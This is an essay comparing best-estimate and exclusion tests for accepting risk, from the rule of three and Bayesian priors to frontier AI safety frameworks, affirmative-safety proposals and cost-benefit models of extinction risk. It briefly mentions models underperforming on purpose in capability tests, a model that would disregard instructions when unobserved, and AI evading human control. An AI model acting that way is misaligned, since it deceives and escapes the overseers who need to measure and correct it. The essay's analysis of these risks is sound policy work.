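# Ruling a risk out versus estimating it: how the choice of test changes what counts as acceptable AI risk

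## Best estimates, upper bounds and what each says about a risk

Risk acceptance is the step where a regulator or company decides whether an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It requires an assessment of the risk, a limit, and a rule for comparing the two. Under a *best-estimate test*, a risk is acceptable if a single central estimate of it, usually the mean or median of the values the evidence suggests, is below the limit. Under an *exclusion test*, a risk is acceptable only if the evidence rules out, with a stated confidence such as 95%, that it exceeds the limit. Engineers, drug regulators and toxicologists have used both rules for decades. The choice between them now matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

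The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose an engineer runs a device 1,000 times without a failure, and the limit is 2 failures per 1,000 uses. The observed failure rate is 0. If the engineer initially treated every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the mean of the engineer's updated beliefs is about 1 in 1,000. The *upper bound*, the highest failure probability compatible with the trials at 95% confidence, is about 3 in 1,000. The device therefore passes on the observed rate and the mean but fails on the upper bound.

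The limit of 2 in 1,000 is a *risk threshold*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. US aviation rules, for example, set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. A *cost-benefit test* has no fixed limit, so a risk of any size is acceptable if the activity's expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Regulators may also treat a risk as *de minimis*, or too small to need regulation. A common figure is one in a million over a lifetime, which comes from cancer regulation.

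### Where the upper bound comes from

The figure of 3 in 1,000 takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the chance of failure on each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials with no failure is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

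Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 trials it gives 3 in 1,000, compared with an exact figure of 2.99 in 1,000. The approximation is close even for short runs. With 20 trials it gives 15%, compared with an exact figure of 14%.

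The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to check the claims of surgeons who reported no deaths in their keyhole operations. They took a dozen or so published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. The observed rate was zero in every series, so the bounds differed only because the number of patients did.

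The 3 in the rule comes from the choice of 95% confidence. At 99% the bound is about 4.6/n, so the same 1,000 clean trials would give an upper bound of 4.6 failures in 1,000. The confidence level is as much a policy choice as the threshold is, and a higher level requires more trials. To get the upper bound under 2 in 1,000, the engineer needs 1,497 trials without a failure at 95% confidence and 2,301 at 99%. Getting the mean under 2 in 1,000 takes 499, starting from the same open-minded position as before. The observed failure rate would be under 2 in 1,000 after a single successful trial, because it would be zero.

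Each rule also leads to a different kind of mistake. Koessler and colleagues call it a false negative when someone wrongly judges a dangerous activity to be below the threshold, and a false positive when someone wrongly judges a safe one to be above it. With 499 trials and a test on the mean, a device that fails at twice the permitted rate would pass about 14% of the time. With 1,497 trials and a test on the upper bound, a device exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. But a device that fails at half the permitted rate would pass only 22% of the time, because a single failure is enough to reject it. An engineer who wants to be reasonably sure that a good device passes has to run many more trials than the minimum, or build a device far safer than the limit requires.

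### What 95% confidence means

The 95% attached to the upper bound describes the method used to compute it. If many engineers each ran 1,000 trials on their own device and computed a bound this way, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above their device's true failure rate. The method doesn't give the probability that any one of those bounds is correct. Concluding that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000 therefore requires a further assumption.

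The confidence level of a procedure is not the probability that a particular interval it produces contains the true value. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a deliberately silly example. Two numbers are drawn from a population to estimate its mean. If the first is larger than the second, the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity. Otherwise the interval is empty. This procedure is right half of the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who looks at a particular interval knows for certain whether it contains the true mean. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether one could attach the stated probability to an interval already computed, and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

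Few people who use confidence intervals interpret them correctly. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found misinterpretations in every group. A common mistake was to treat a confidence interval as a range that probably contains the true value. A regulator who writes "95% confidence" into a rule should expect most readers to interpret it as a probability.

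The second problem, which is more serious for an exclusion test, is that data rule out a value only if certain assumptions hold, and even then only at a given confidence level. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists among 25 common errors the belief that the data have "refuted (or excluded)" any value outside a 95% interval. The engineer's bound assumes that the trials were independent, the failure rate stayed the same throughout, the conditions resembled real use, and nobody missed a failure, and any of these assumptions may be false. If the trials all took place in a warm laboratory and customers will use the device in the snow, the bound of 3 in 1,000 applies only to laboratory conditions, and more trials there will not help.

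Bayesian statistics can provide the statement people want, a probability for the failure rate itself. This requires a *prior distribution*, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before the trials. The trials update the prior into a *posterior distribution*, and the value with 95% of the posterior below it is a 95% *credible bound*. With the engineer's uniform prior, the posterior after 1,000 clean trials is the Beta(1, 1001) distribution. Its mean is 1 in 1,002 and its 95% credible bound is 2.99 in 1,000, which matches the confidence bound to two decimal places. Unlike a confidence bound, the posterior also allows the engineer to say that the failure rate has about a 13% chance of being above the threshold of 2 in 1,000.

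The drawback of a Bayesian estimate is that it depends on the prior, and heavily so when there have been no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. The new one has been given to 167 patients with no reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its reaction rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Statisticians have several standard priors that supposedly express ignorance, and the credible bound ranges from practically zero to 1.8% depending on which one is used.

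Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst should use what is already known instead of pretending to know nothing. They suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one on average, and is 95% sure that it is no more than five times as risky. With that prior, the data from the 167 patients lower the mean to 0.022% and the credible bound to 0.11%. The new agent then passes even an exclusion test set at the old agent's rate, but this result depends mostly on the prior. Two judgements that sound sensible can imply very optimistic beliefs about the values in between, which may go unexamined. Here, the curve that Winkler and colleagues fit to the doctor's judgements puts half of its weight on reaction rates below two in a billion, a remarkable belief about a new drug that no one has yet taken.

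Winkler and colleagues also object to upper bounds for a reason that does not depend on any prior. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate, and no false positives had previously been recorded. Using the upper bound of 3 in 13,000 as a cautious estimate of that rate puts the chance at under 2%, while using the mean of their posterior puts it at about 5%. The upper bound makes the illness look less likely because a high false-positive rate makes a positive result easier to dismiss. An upper bound on one input to a calculation therefore does not guarantee an upper bound on the result. Winkler and colleagues would rather be "candid" than conservative, by carrying the whole distribution through the calculation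 and choosing a summary at the end. An exclusion test can survive this criticism, provided that it applies the upper bound to the final risk and not to the inputs.

### Which best estimate?

"Best estimate" is an ambiguous term that can refer to, for example, the mean or the observed rate. For the engineer's device, both were below the threshold, so the choice between them didn't matter. For rare and poorly understood harms, the choice can determine whether the risk falls below the threshold, because uncertainty about them tends to span factors of ten. An expert who thinks a risk is around one in a million may also concede that it could be a hundred times higher.

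Such uncertainty is often described with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve and the risk itself has a long tail of high values. Suppose that the median is 1 in a million, so that the true risk is as likely to be above that figure as below it, and that the 95th percentile is 1 in 10,000. The standard deviation of the bell curve, σ, is then ln(100)/1.645, or about 2.8. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is about 50 here, so the mean risk is about 1 in 20,000. The median is therefore below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, while the mean and the 95th percentile are above it.

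| Summary of the same uncertainty | Value | Compared with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ten times below: passes |
| Mean | about 5 in 100,000 | Five times above: fails |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times above: fails |

Either the median or the mean can reasonably be called the best estimate. An expert who wants to be too high as often as too low should give the median. An official who cares about how much harm to expect should use the mean, because it is the overall probability of the harm, averaged over the possible values of the risk. Here the two differ by a factor of fifty, and if a rule requires a "best estimate" without specifying which one, whoever fills in the form has to choose.

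The mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the part of the distribution with the least evidence. In this example, about 88% of it comes from the top 5% of the distribution. An analyst who dismisses the most alarming cases as far-fetched removes most of the mean but barely changes the median. A best-estimate test on the mean can also be stricter than an exclusion test at 95%. For a lognormal quantity with no ceiling, such as expected deaths, this happens when the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, because the mean then lies above the 95th percentile. In most practical cases, the difference between the two tests depends on how wide the uncertainty is.

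Some rules add a safety margin to a best estimate, aiming to combine the benefits of best estimates and upper bounds. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin for more consequential and irreversible harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin, partly to allow for tests that don't reveal everything a model can do. A margin is simpler to apply than an upper bound. But a fixed margin, say a factor of ten, stays the same whether the evidence is ten trials or ten thousand, whereas an upper bound falls as trials without a failure accumulate. If a rule is meant to reward people for finding out more, an upper bound does so automatically, while a fixed margin would have to be renegotiated.

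### No evidence of harm

The tests differ most when there is little evidence of any kind. "There is no evidence that this is harmful" can be true either because a thorough search found nothing or because nobody looked.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) uses the example of a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but had only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they thought worth detecting. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval allowed for a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Altman and Bland also listed public health questions on which officials were then offering the reassurance of "no evidence", including whether a brain disease of cattle could pass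 to people and whether antimony in cot mattresses caused sudden infant deaths. Within a year, the British government announced a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal disease in humans. An expert committee investigated the mattress theory and found no support for it. Officials had given the same reassurance in both cases, so it did not help people tell which fear was justified.

In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that there is no effect and checks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, cites an estimate that around half of scientific research papers wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect, and explains to biologists how to show that an effect is small. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then assumes that the effect is at least that large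 and checks whether the data would be surprising. If they would, the researcher can conclude that any effect is too small to matter. If not, the result is inconclusive and the researcher needs more data. Halsey's version checks for effects in both directions, but an exclusion test for a risk only has to check one, because a device that is safer than the limit is acceptable. In the engineer's case, the assumed failure rate is 2 in 1,000. A device with that rate would still get through 1,000 trials without a failure about 13.5% of the time. Because this is above 5%, the engineer can't reject the assumption at the 5% level, and the exclusion test fails.

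Under an upper-bound test, missing evidence counts against an activity. With 1,000 clean trials the upper bound is 0.3%, with 100 it is about 3%, and with ten it is about 26%. With no trials it is 100%, which would fail any useful threshold. The observed rate is zero after either ten or ten thousand clean trials, so a developer who reports only that rate has no reason to keep testing. A best-estimate test based on a posterior falls between these two. If the assessors start from a uniform prior, a lack of trials also counts heavily against the activity. If they start from a firm belief that the harm is remote, the activity can pass before anyone has tested anything, and whether it should have passed depends on whether that belief was well founded.

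### Frontier AI and the three questions

The debate about frontier AI often returns to three harms that society could not easily absorb or reverse. In weapons misuse, a model helps someone to build a biological weapon, for example, or to attack critical infrastructure through its computers. In loss of control, AI systems evade human control and cause large-scale harm on their own. In a runaway automation of AI research, AI systems take over the work of building their successors, and capabilities advance faster than people can test or restrain them. Koessler and colleagues give an example of how a company could accept such a risk: it releases a system knowing that this adds 0.01% to the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

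No one can run 1,000 independent trials of a catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control, and that developers have little guidance on how to present uncertain estimates without making them look firmer than they are. In practice, companies mostly use *capability thresholds* in place of risk thresholds. These are levels of ability in a model that trigger stronger safeguards. The choice between the two tests still applies. A company can ask whether a model *probably* lacks a dangerous ability, or whether its tests have *ruled out* that ability.

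The *burden of proof* determines which party must supply the evidence and which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The engineer's 1,000 trials are compatible with both a failure rate of zero and one of 3 in 1,000. Given those trials, the device stays off the market if the maker must show that the rate is below 2 in 1,000, but stays on the market if a regulator must show that the rate is above 2 in 1,000 before stopping sales.

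For the device, enough evidence meant 499, 1,497 or 2,301 clean trials, depending on the test and the confidence level. For an AI model, it is much less clear what counts as a trial. A thousand prompts written by the same team on the same afternoon are not a thousand independent trials, and a model that fails a dangerous task under one set of instructions may succeed under another.

Koessler and colleagues describe consequences for failing a test that are milder than a ban, such as notifying the board or a regulator, further testing by outsiders, or added safeguards before release. They recommend that risk thresholds inform these decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. A strict exclusion test is much easier to accept if failing it means a month of extra testing than if it means the model is never released.

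## The case for requiring that catastrophic AI risk be ruled out

People who want catastrophic AI risks ruled out usually argue by analogy with aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The makers of these products must show that they are safe enough before selling or running them, and a clean record so far is not enough. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) compares AI developers to a Boeing head of safety who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

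A best-estimate test would ground that aircraft too. The case for an exclusion test has to cover the harder situation in which a developer sincerely believes the risk is small but cannot show it.

### What the company frameworks leave out

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are written rules for catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer compared five of the frameworks with practice in older industries. The essay gives their own views, but it appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous.

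None of the five companies gave a figure for the risk it would accept once all safeguards were in place, or a procedure for estimating that risk. Without such a figure, nobody can tell how strict their capability thresholds are. OpenAI came closest, with a qualitative scale. It would not release a model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, but it would continue to develop one rated "high", a level that included automated cyberattacks on well-defended targets.

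The companies also relied heavily on tests of what their models can do. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools, or it may have underperformed on purpose. Test results are therefore a lower bound on a model's abilities, while an exclusion test needs an upper bound. Collman and colleagues argue that companies treat the lower bound as if it were the upper one, and they illustrate this by adding missing words to company documents. For example, they insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its baseline safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to investigate and overrule a false alarm, but included no way to find a danger that the tests had missed.

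The third gap concerns risks that nobody has thought of. Meta considered a catastrophe only if its staff could identify a causal path to it and simulate a scenario along that path. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand persuasion well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could justify this omission by arguing that the risk from persuasion is below some stated percentage, but not by citing its own ignorance. They want estimates of total risk to include an allowance for unforeseen dangers. They argue that even a rough guess would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

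The essay's recommendations are less strict than its criticism. It asks Google DeepMind, for example, for either a probability estimate or an upper bound, with the reasoning behind it. It also calls on developers to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits, which is a cost-benefit test. Yet it concludes that the bar for superintelligence is "to prevent any errors of this kind, globally and indefinitely". These positions are compatible only if extinction is such a great loss that almost no benefit could outweigh it. The essay shows that the companies had not ruled out catastrophe, but it does not establish that they should be required to.

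The five documents date from December 2023 to March 2025, and several companies have since rewritten theirs, but critics still complain about missing numbers. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, recommended that Anthropic replace loosely defined criteria with quantitative thresholds tied to risk. No company got more than a D for existential safety. The grading panel was not neutral, since two of its eight experts, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, had argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety. But when the New York City Council held a hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google still could not say how big the risk was, as Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

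### Who should show what

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose an approach of the same name, in which regulators would set a threshold for each type of catastrophe and developers must show that their activities keep the risk below it. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. Their illustrative threshold is 1 in 100,000 for both AI-enabled biological weapons and a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They do not specify a period, although 1 in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 per century.

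Wasil and colleagues are more specific about evidence, which could come from a model's outputs, internal workings or training. In one exercise, a developer trains two models that behave identically in a set of situations. One follows instructions, and the other would disregard them if it inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer must then tell them apart by examining their internal workings. In a harder version, there are 100 models and an unknown number are deceptive. If the developer's tools cannot find the deceptive ones, good behaviour in tests does little to rule out deception in a real model.

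This proposal assigns the burden of proof but doesn't specify whether the mean estimate or an upper bound, such as the 95% bound, has to be below the threshold. Wasil and colleagues treat poor understanding of a system as a source of risk, which favours the upper bound. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work between developers and governments in a similar way, and adds that governments will need the expertise to check what developers submit.

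Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, sets a far lower limit. In the Future of Life Institute's index, he asked companies for "proof" that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. He used the same figure in his testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He said that people need "to have confidence" that the risk is no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. He also said that it is very difficult to put a percentage on extinction risk, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. Russell is therefore in effect asking for an exclusion test, although he gives no confidence level.

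Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell argues the industry is off by a factor of ten million, because some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten. This compares an annual limit with a risk that has no stated period. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes an estimate that does have a period, from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, which is still a million times Russell's limit, so the correction makes little practical difference.

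Russell wants governments to enforce the limit before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development to allow more time for safety work. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (*Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати*, 2026), Russell replied that a new aircraft enters service only after it passes its tests and a government certifies it, and that it is acceptable for this to take more than a year.

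Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, wants each AI company to calculate the probability of losing control of advanced AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant". The name comes from a story, which the paper describes as apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton calculated the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark's own figure is 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He wants the companies to agree on a method, and he thinks their results would create political pressure for safety rules. A calculation becomes a test only when someone sets a limit on the acceptable risk, but a risk of 90% would fail any test that anyone has proposed.

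The Statement on Superintelligence, which Nobel laureates and celebrities signed in October 2025, calls for a ban on AI that far surpasses people until experts agree that it can be developed safely, as The World reported in *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). Lifting the ban would also require strong public support. The statement sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and the signatories did not specify who should produce the evidence for the scientific consensus.

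*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It calls on readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power", but does not ask anyone to show that the risk has been ruled out. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's safety branding ahead of its stock market listing. The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for arguing that AI should develop faster, so their agreement on Anthropic does not imply agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Anthony Aguirre, a signatory who runs the Future of Life Institute, made a more concrete demand, saying that Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing self-improving AI and push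 for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

### Irreversible harm, consent and incentives

Supporters give three main reasons for a strict test: society could not undo the harm, the people exposed to it have not agreed to it, and developers gain from low estimates. Any of these could justify requiring that the risk be ruled out, or only setting a lower threshold for the best estimate of it.

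Irreversibility justifies a lower threshold, because a permanent loss is larger than a temporary one. It also prevents people from learning by trial and error. Collman and colleagues point out that society tolerated mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt was invented. Many people died because of that delay, but society survived and could adopt the seat belt.

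Irreversibility supports an exclusion test only if waiting brings information. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500 and a well-understood system has a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000. A poorly understood system has a 10% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 100 and a 90% chance of carrying none, so its mean risk is also 1 in 1,000. Both systems pass a best-estimate test on the mean, but the poorly understood one fails an exclusion test that requires 95% confidence that the risk is below the threshold. If the decision could never be postponed, treating them differently would be hard to justify, because they are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. But if a year of research would reveal whether the poorly understood system is dangerous, there is a reason to wait that does not apply to the other system. When research cannot reduce the uncertainty in a reasonable time, irreversibility supports only a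 lower threshold.

The argument from consent is mostly about the level of the threshold and who gets to set it. Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell has accused technology executives of playing Russian roulette. In Russian roulette the odds are known exactly, so the best estimate and the upper bound are the same, but it is still wrong to play with someone else's life without their consent. The requirement of public support in the Statement on Superintelligence addresses this objection more directly than any statistical test could.

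Consent gives some indirect support to an exclusion test. Best estimates of rare harms depend heavily on the prior, and the people exposed to an AI system may not share the developer's prior. If the upper bound on the risk stays below the threshold even with a sceptic's prior, the developer can make a case to people who have no particular reason to trust it.

One argument for an exclusion test is that developers' incentives tend to make them understate risk. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest accounting would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether frontier AI companies should exist. They infer this from what the frameworks omit, and concede that honest mistakes and habit may explain some of the omissions. If regulators knew that developers understated risks by a factor of ten, they could keep the best-estimate test and lower the threshold by the same factor,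 but they don't know the factor. An exclusion test at least removes the reward for not looking for problems. But a developer could still lower the upper bound misleadingly by running thousands of easy tests that a dangerous model would pass. The argument therefore supports an exclusion test only if someone other than the developer designs or checks the tests.

### A ban under another name?

An obvious objection to Russell's limit is that no developer could meet it, so it would in effect be a ban. By the rule of three, a developer relying only on its operating record would need 300 million years without a loss of control to show, at 95% confidence, that the annual risk is below one in a hundred million.

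Some supporters accept this. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless developers provide affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Under this proposal, developers would have to find new ways to demonstrate safety before going ahead.

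Others who want to stop the development of superintelligence do not ask for proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a computer chip whose design provably prevents a program from changing a certain memory cell. An attacker can still change the cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, because real transistors do not behave exactly like the ones in the proof. Soares and Yudkowsky approve of "society taking justified risks", but they compare AI to a car speeding towards a cliff, not to one with faulty seat belts. They think that superintelligence built with current knowledge would predictably kill everyone, so for them it fails even a best-estimate test. Their argument gives no reason to stop to someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and has a threshold of 1 in 1,000,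 but an exclusion test would if that person could not show that the risk is below the threshold.

The objection is correct about a limit of one in a hundred million, at least with current methods. It is weaker against the proposal by Wasil and colleagues, who describe evidence that a developer could try to produce, although they acknowledge that much of the necessary science is still at an early stage. Even if the requirement amounts to a ban, whether it is wrong depends on how long the ban would last and what people would lose in the meantime.

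A second objection is that a numerical requirement encourages developers to invent numbers. A developer who has to show a risk of one in a hundred million could list four safeguards, estimate that each fails 1 time in 100, and multiply. That gives the required figure, but it is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If one trick defeats all four, the real figure is 1 in 100. Some advocates of strict limits share this worry and would prefer general caution to a rule that rewards developers for claiming tiny probabilities. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who considers the risk of losing control significant and supports a slowdown, says that experts are guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

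Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute any numbers that companies publish, and see this as much of the reason to publish them. A critic can challenge the assumption that four safeguards fail independently, but has little to dispute in a statement that the safeguards are "adequate". If companies will not publish their estimates, Collman and colleagues would accept closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the skill to spot inadequate work and the power to halt dangerous research. Without such reviewers, a numerical exclusion test would favour the developer most willing to invent a low risk estimate.

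## The case for weighing best estimates against benefits

Many economists would judge AI by a cost-benefit test that uses the mean risk. They accept that society should be cautious about severe harms, but they want that caution applied in the decision, where people can see what society gives up for it, and not in the estimate of the risk.

### Keeping caution out of the estimate

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser made this argument about US agencies that relied on deliberately high estimates of cancer risk. In the procedure they prefer, scientists list the plausible values of a risk and judge how likely each is. Officials then compare the resulting mean with the costs and benefits of each option. Officials who think a death from cancer is worse than a death in a car accident can give cancer deaths more weight, and critics can see that weight and dispute it.

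Officials who see only a final, inflated risk estimate can't tell how much caution went into it. If a risk is the product of five factors and scientists double each of them to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. Some officials will take that figure literally, while others will decide that the scientists always exaggerate.

Inflated estimates also misdirect effort. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but scientists overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator going by these estimates who restricts only one of them will pick the wrong one.

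Nichols and Zeckhauser's main example is a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A gives cancer to 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving cancer to 1 in 1,000. Many people would choose A, because B might be ten times worse. But the mean risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk from A. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 5,000 and an exclusion test at 99% confidence would approve A and reject B. This would double the mean risk to anyone who has to use one of them.

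Nichols and Zeckhauser answer the common objection that people are risk-averse by arguing that risk aversion is a preference about outcomes. A homeowner who thinks a fire is unlikely may still pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100, because losing a house hurts far more than paying a premium. With the chemicals, each person either gets cancer or doesn't, so only the probability matters.

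The example assumes that someone has to choose now. If waiting would bring information, an expected-value calculation can include a third option, studying B first, and weigh the value of the findings against the downside of delay.

The argument applies less clearly to catastrophes, where everyone suffers the same outcome at once. Some people think that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths, and some analysts have suggested that the loss rises with the square of the number killed. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that, under that rule, society should do no more to prevent a million separate deaths than to prevent one accident that kills 1,000. They doubt that a single large accident is worse, but if it is, they would raise the estimate of the harm, not of its probability. Extinction is a harder case than any accident they discuss because it also prevents future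 generations from existing. That is a reason to count the harm as very large, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

### The risks of doing nothing

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) criticises the rule that an activity must stop unless its proponents can show it is safe, because doing nothing also creates risks. A regulator who applied the rule consistently would have to forbid both approving a new drug, because it may have side effects, and refusing to approve it, because patients may die without it. Sunstein therefore calls the principle "literally paralyzing". In practice, people avoid this paralysis by considering only some risks, usually the ones that new activities create.

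In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) found this pattern at the US Food and Drug Administration. They argue that the agency worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about holding back a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Victims of a harmful drug can often identify themselves, but patients who would have survived with an unapproved drug usually never learn that it would have saved them.

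Sunstein criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which, as he notes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. He later made an exception in *Laws of Fear* (2005), proposing an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can say how likely it is. Under this principle, regulators should pay special attention to the worst case while still considering what their precautions cost. Whether the exception covers AI depends on whether anyone can usefully estimate the probability of catastrophe. It also gives clear advice only if not developing AI has no catastrophic worst case of its own.

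### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies a cost-benefit test to AI and extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time probability δ that AI immediately kills everyone. Let U₀ be the total wellbeing of present and future people without AI, with later years discounted, and let U_AI be the total if AI succeeds. Extinction counts as zero. Using AI is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U_AI is greater than U₀, so the highest acceptable extinction probability is:

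δ* = 1 − U₀ / U_AI

If success would double total wellbeing, for example, society should accept a risk of up to 50%. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much wellbeing would rise if people became much richer. Economists describe this relationship with a curvature parameter, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling, however rich people become.

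Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption, based on the figures that US policymakers use. With γ = 2, a person's annual wellbeing is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. That is 6 today, 6.9 for someone ten times richer, and 7 for someone infinitely rich. Adding up the discounted years gives about 325 without AI and 342 with it, so δ* is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and δ* to 7.1%.

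| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI also improves medicine enough to halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling on the value of wealth does not apply to extra years of life, so they justify much more risk. Most of the case for accepting a large extinction risk therefore depends on better medicine, at least if γ is 2 or more.

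Only the mean of δ matters in this model, so a well-understood risk and a poorly understood one with the same mean lead to the same decision. But the test is not necessarily lenient. Jones's later work cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and whose mean estimate was above 10%. All of these figures exceed the model's limit of 4.9% for γ = 2 and no medical gains.

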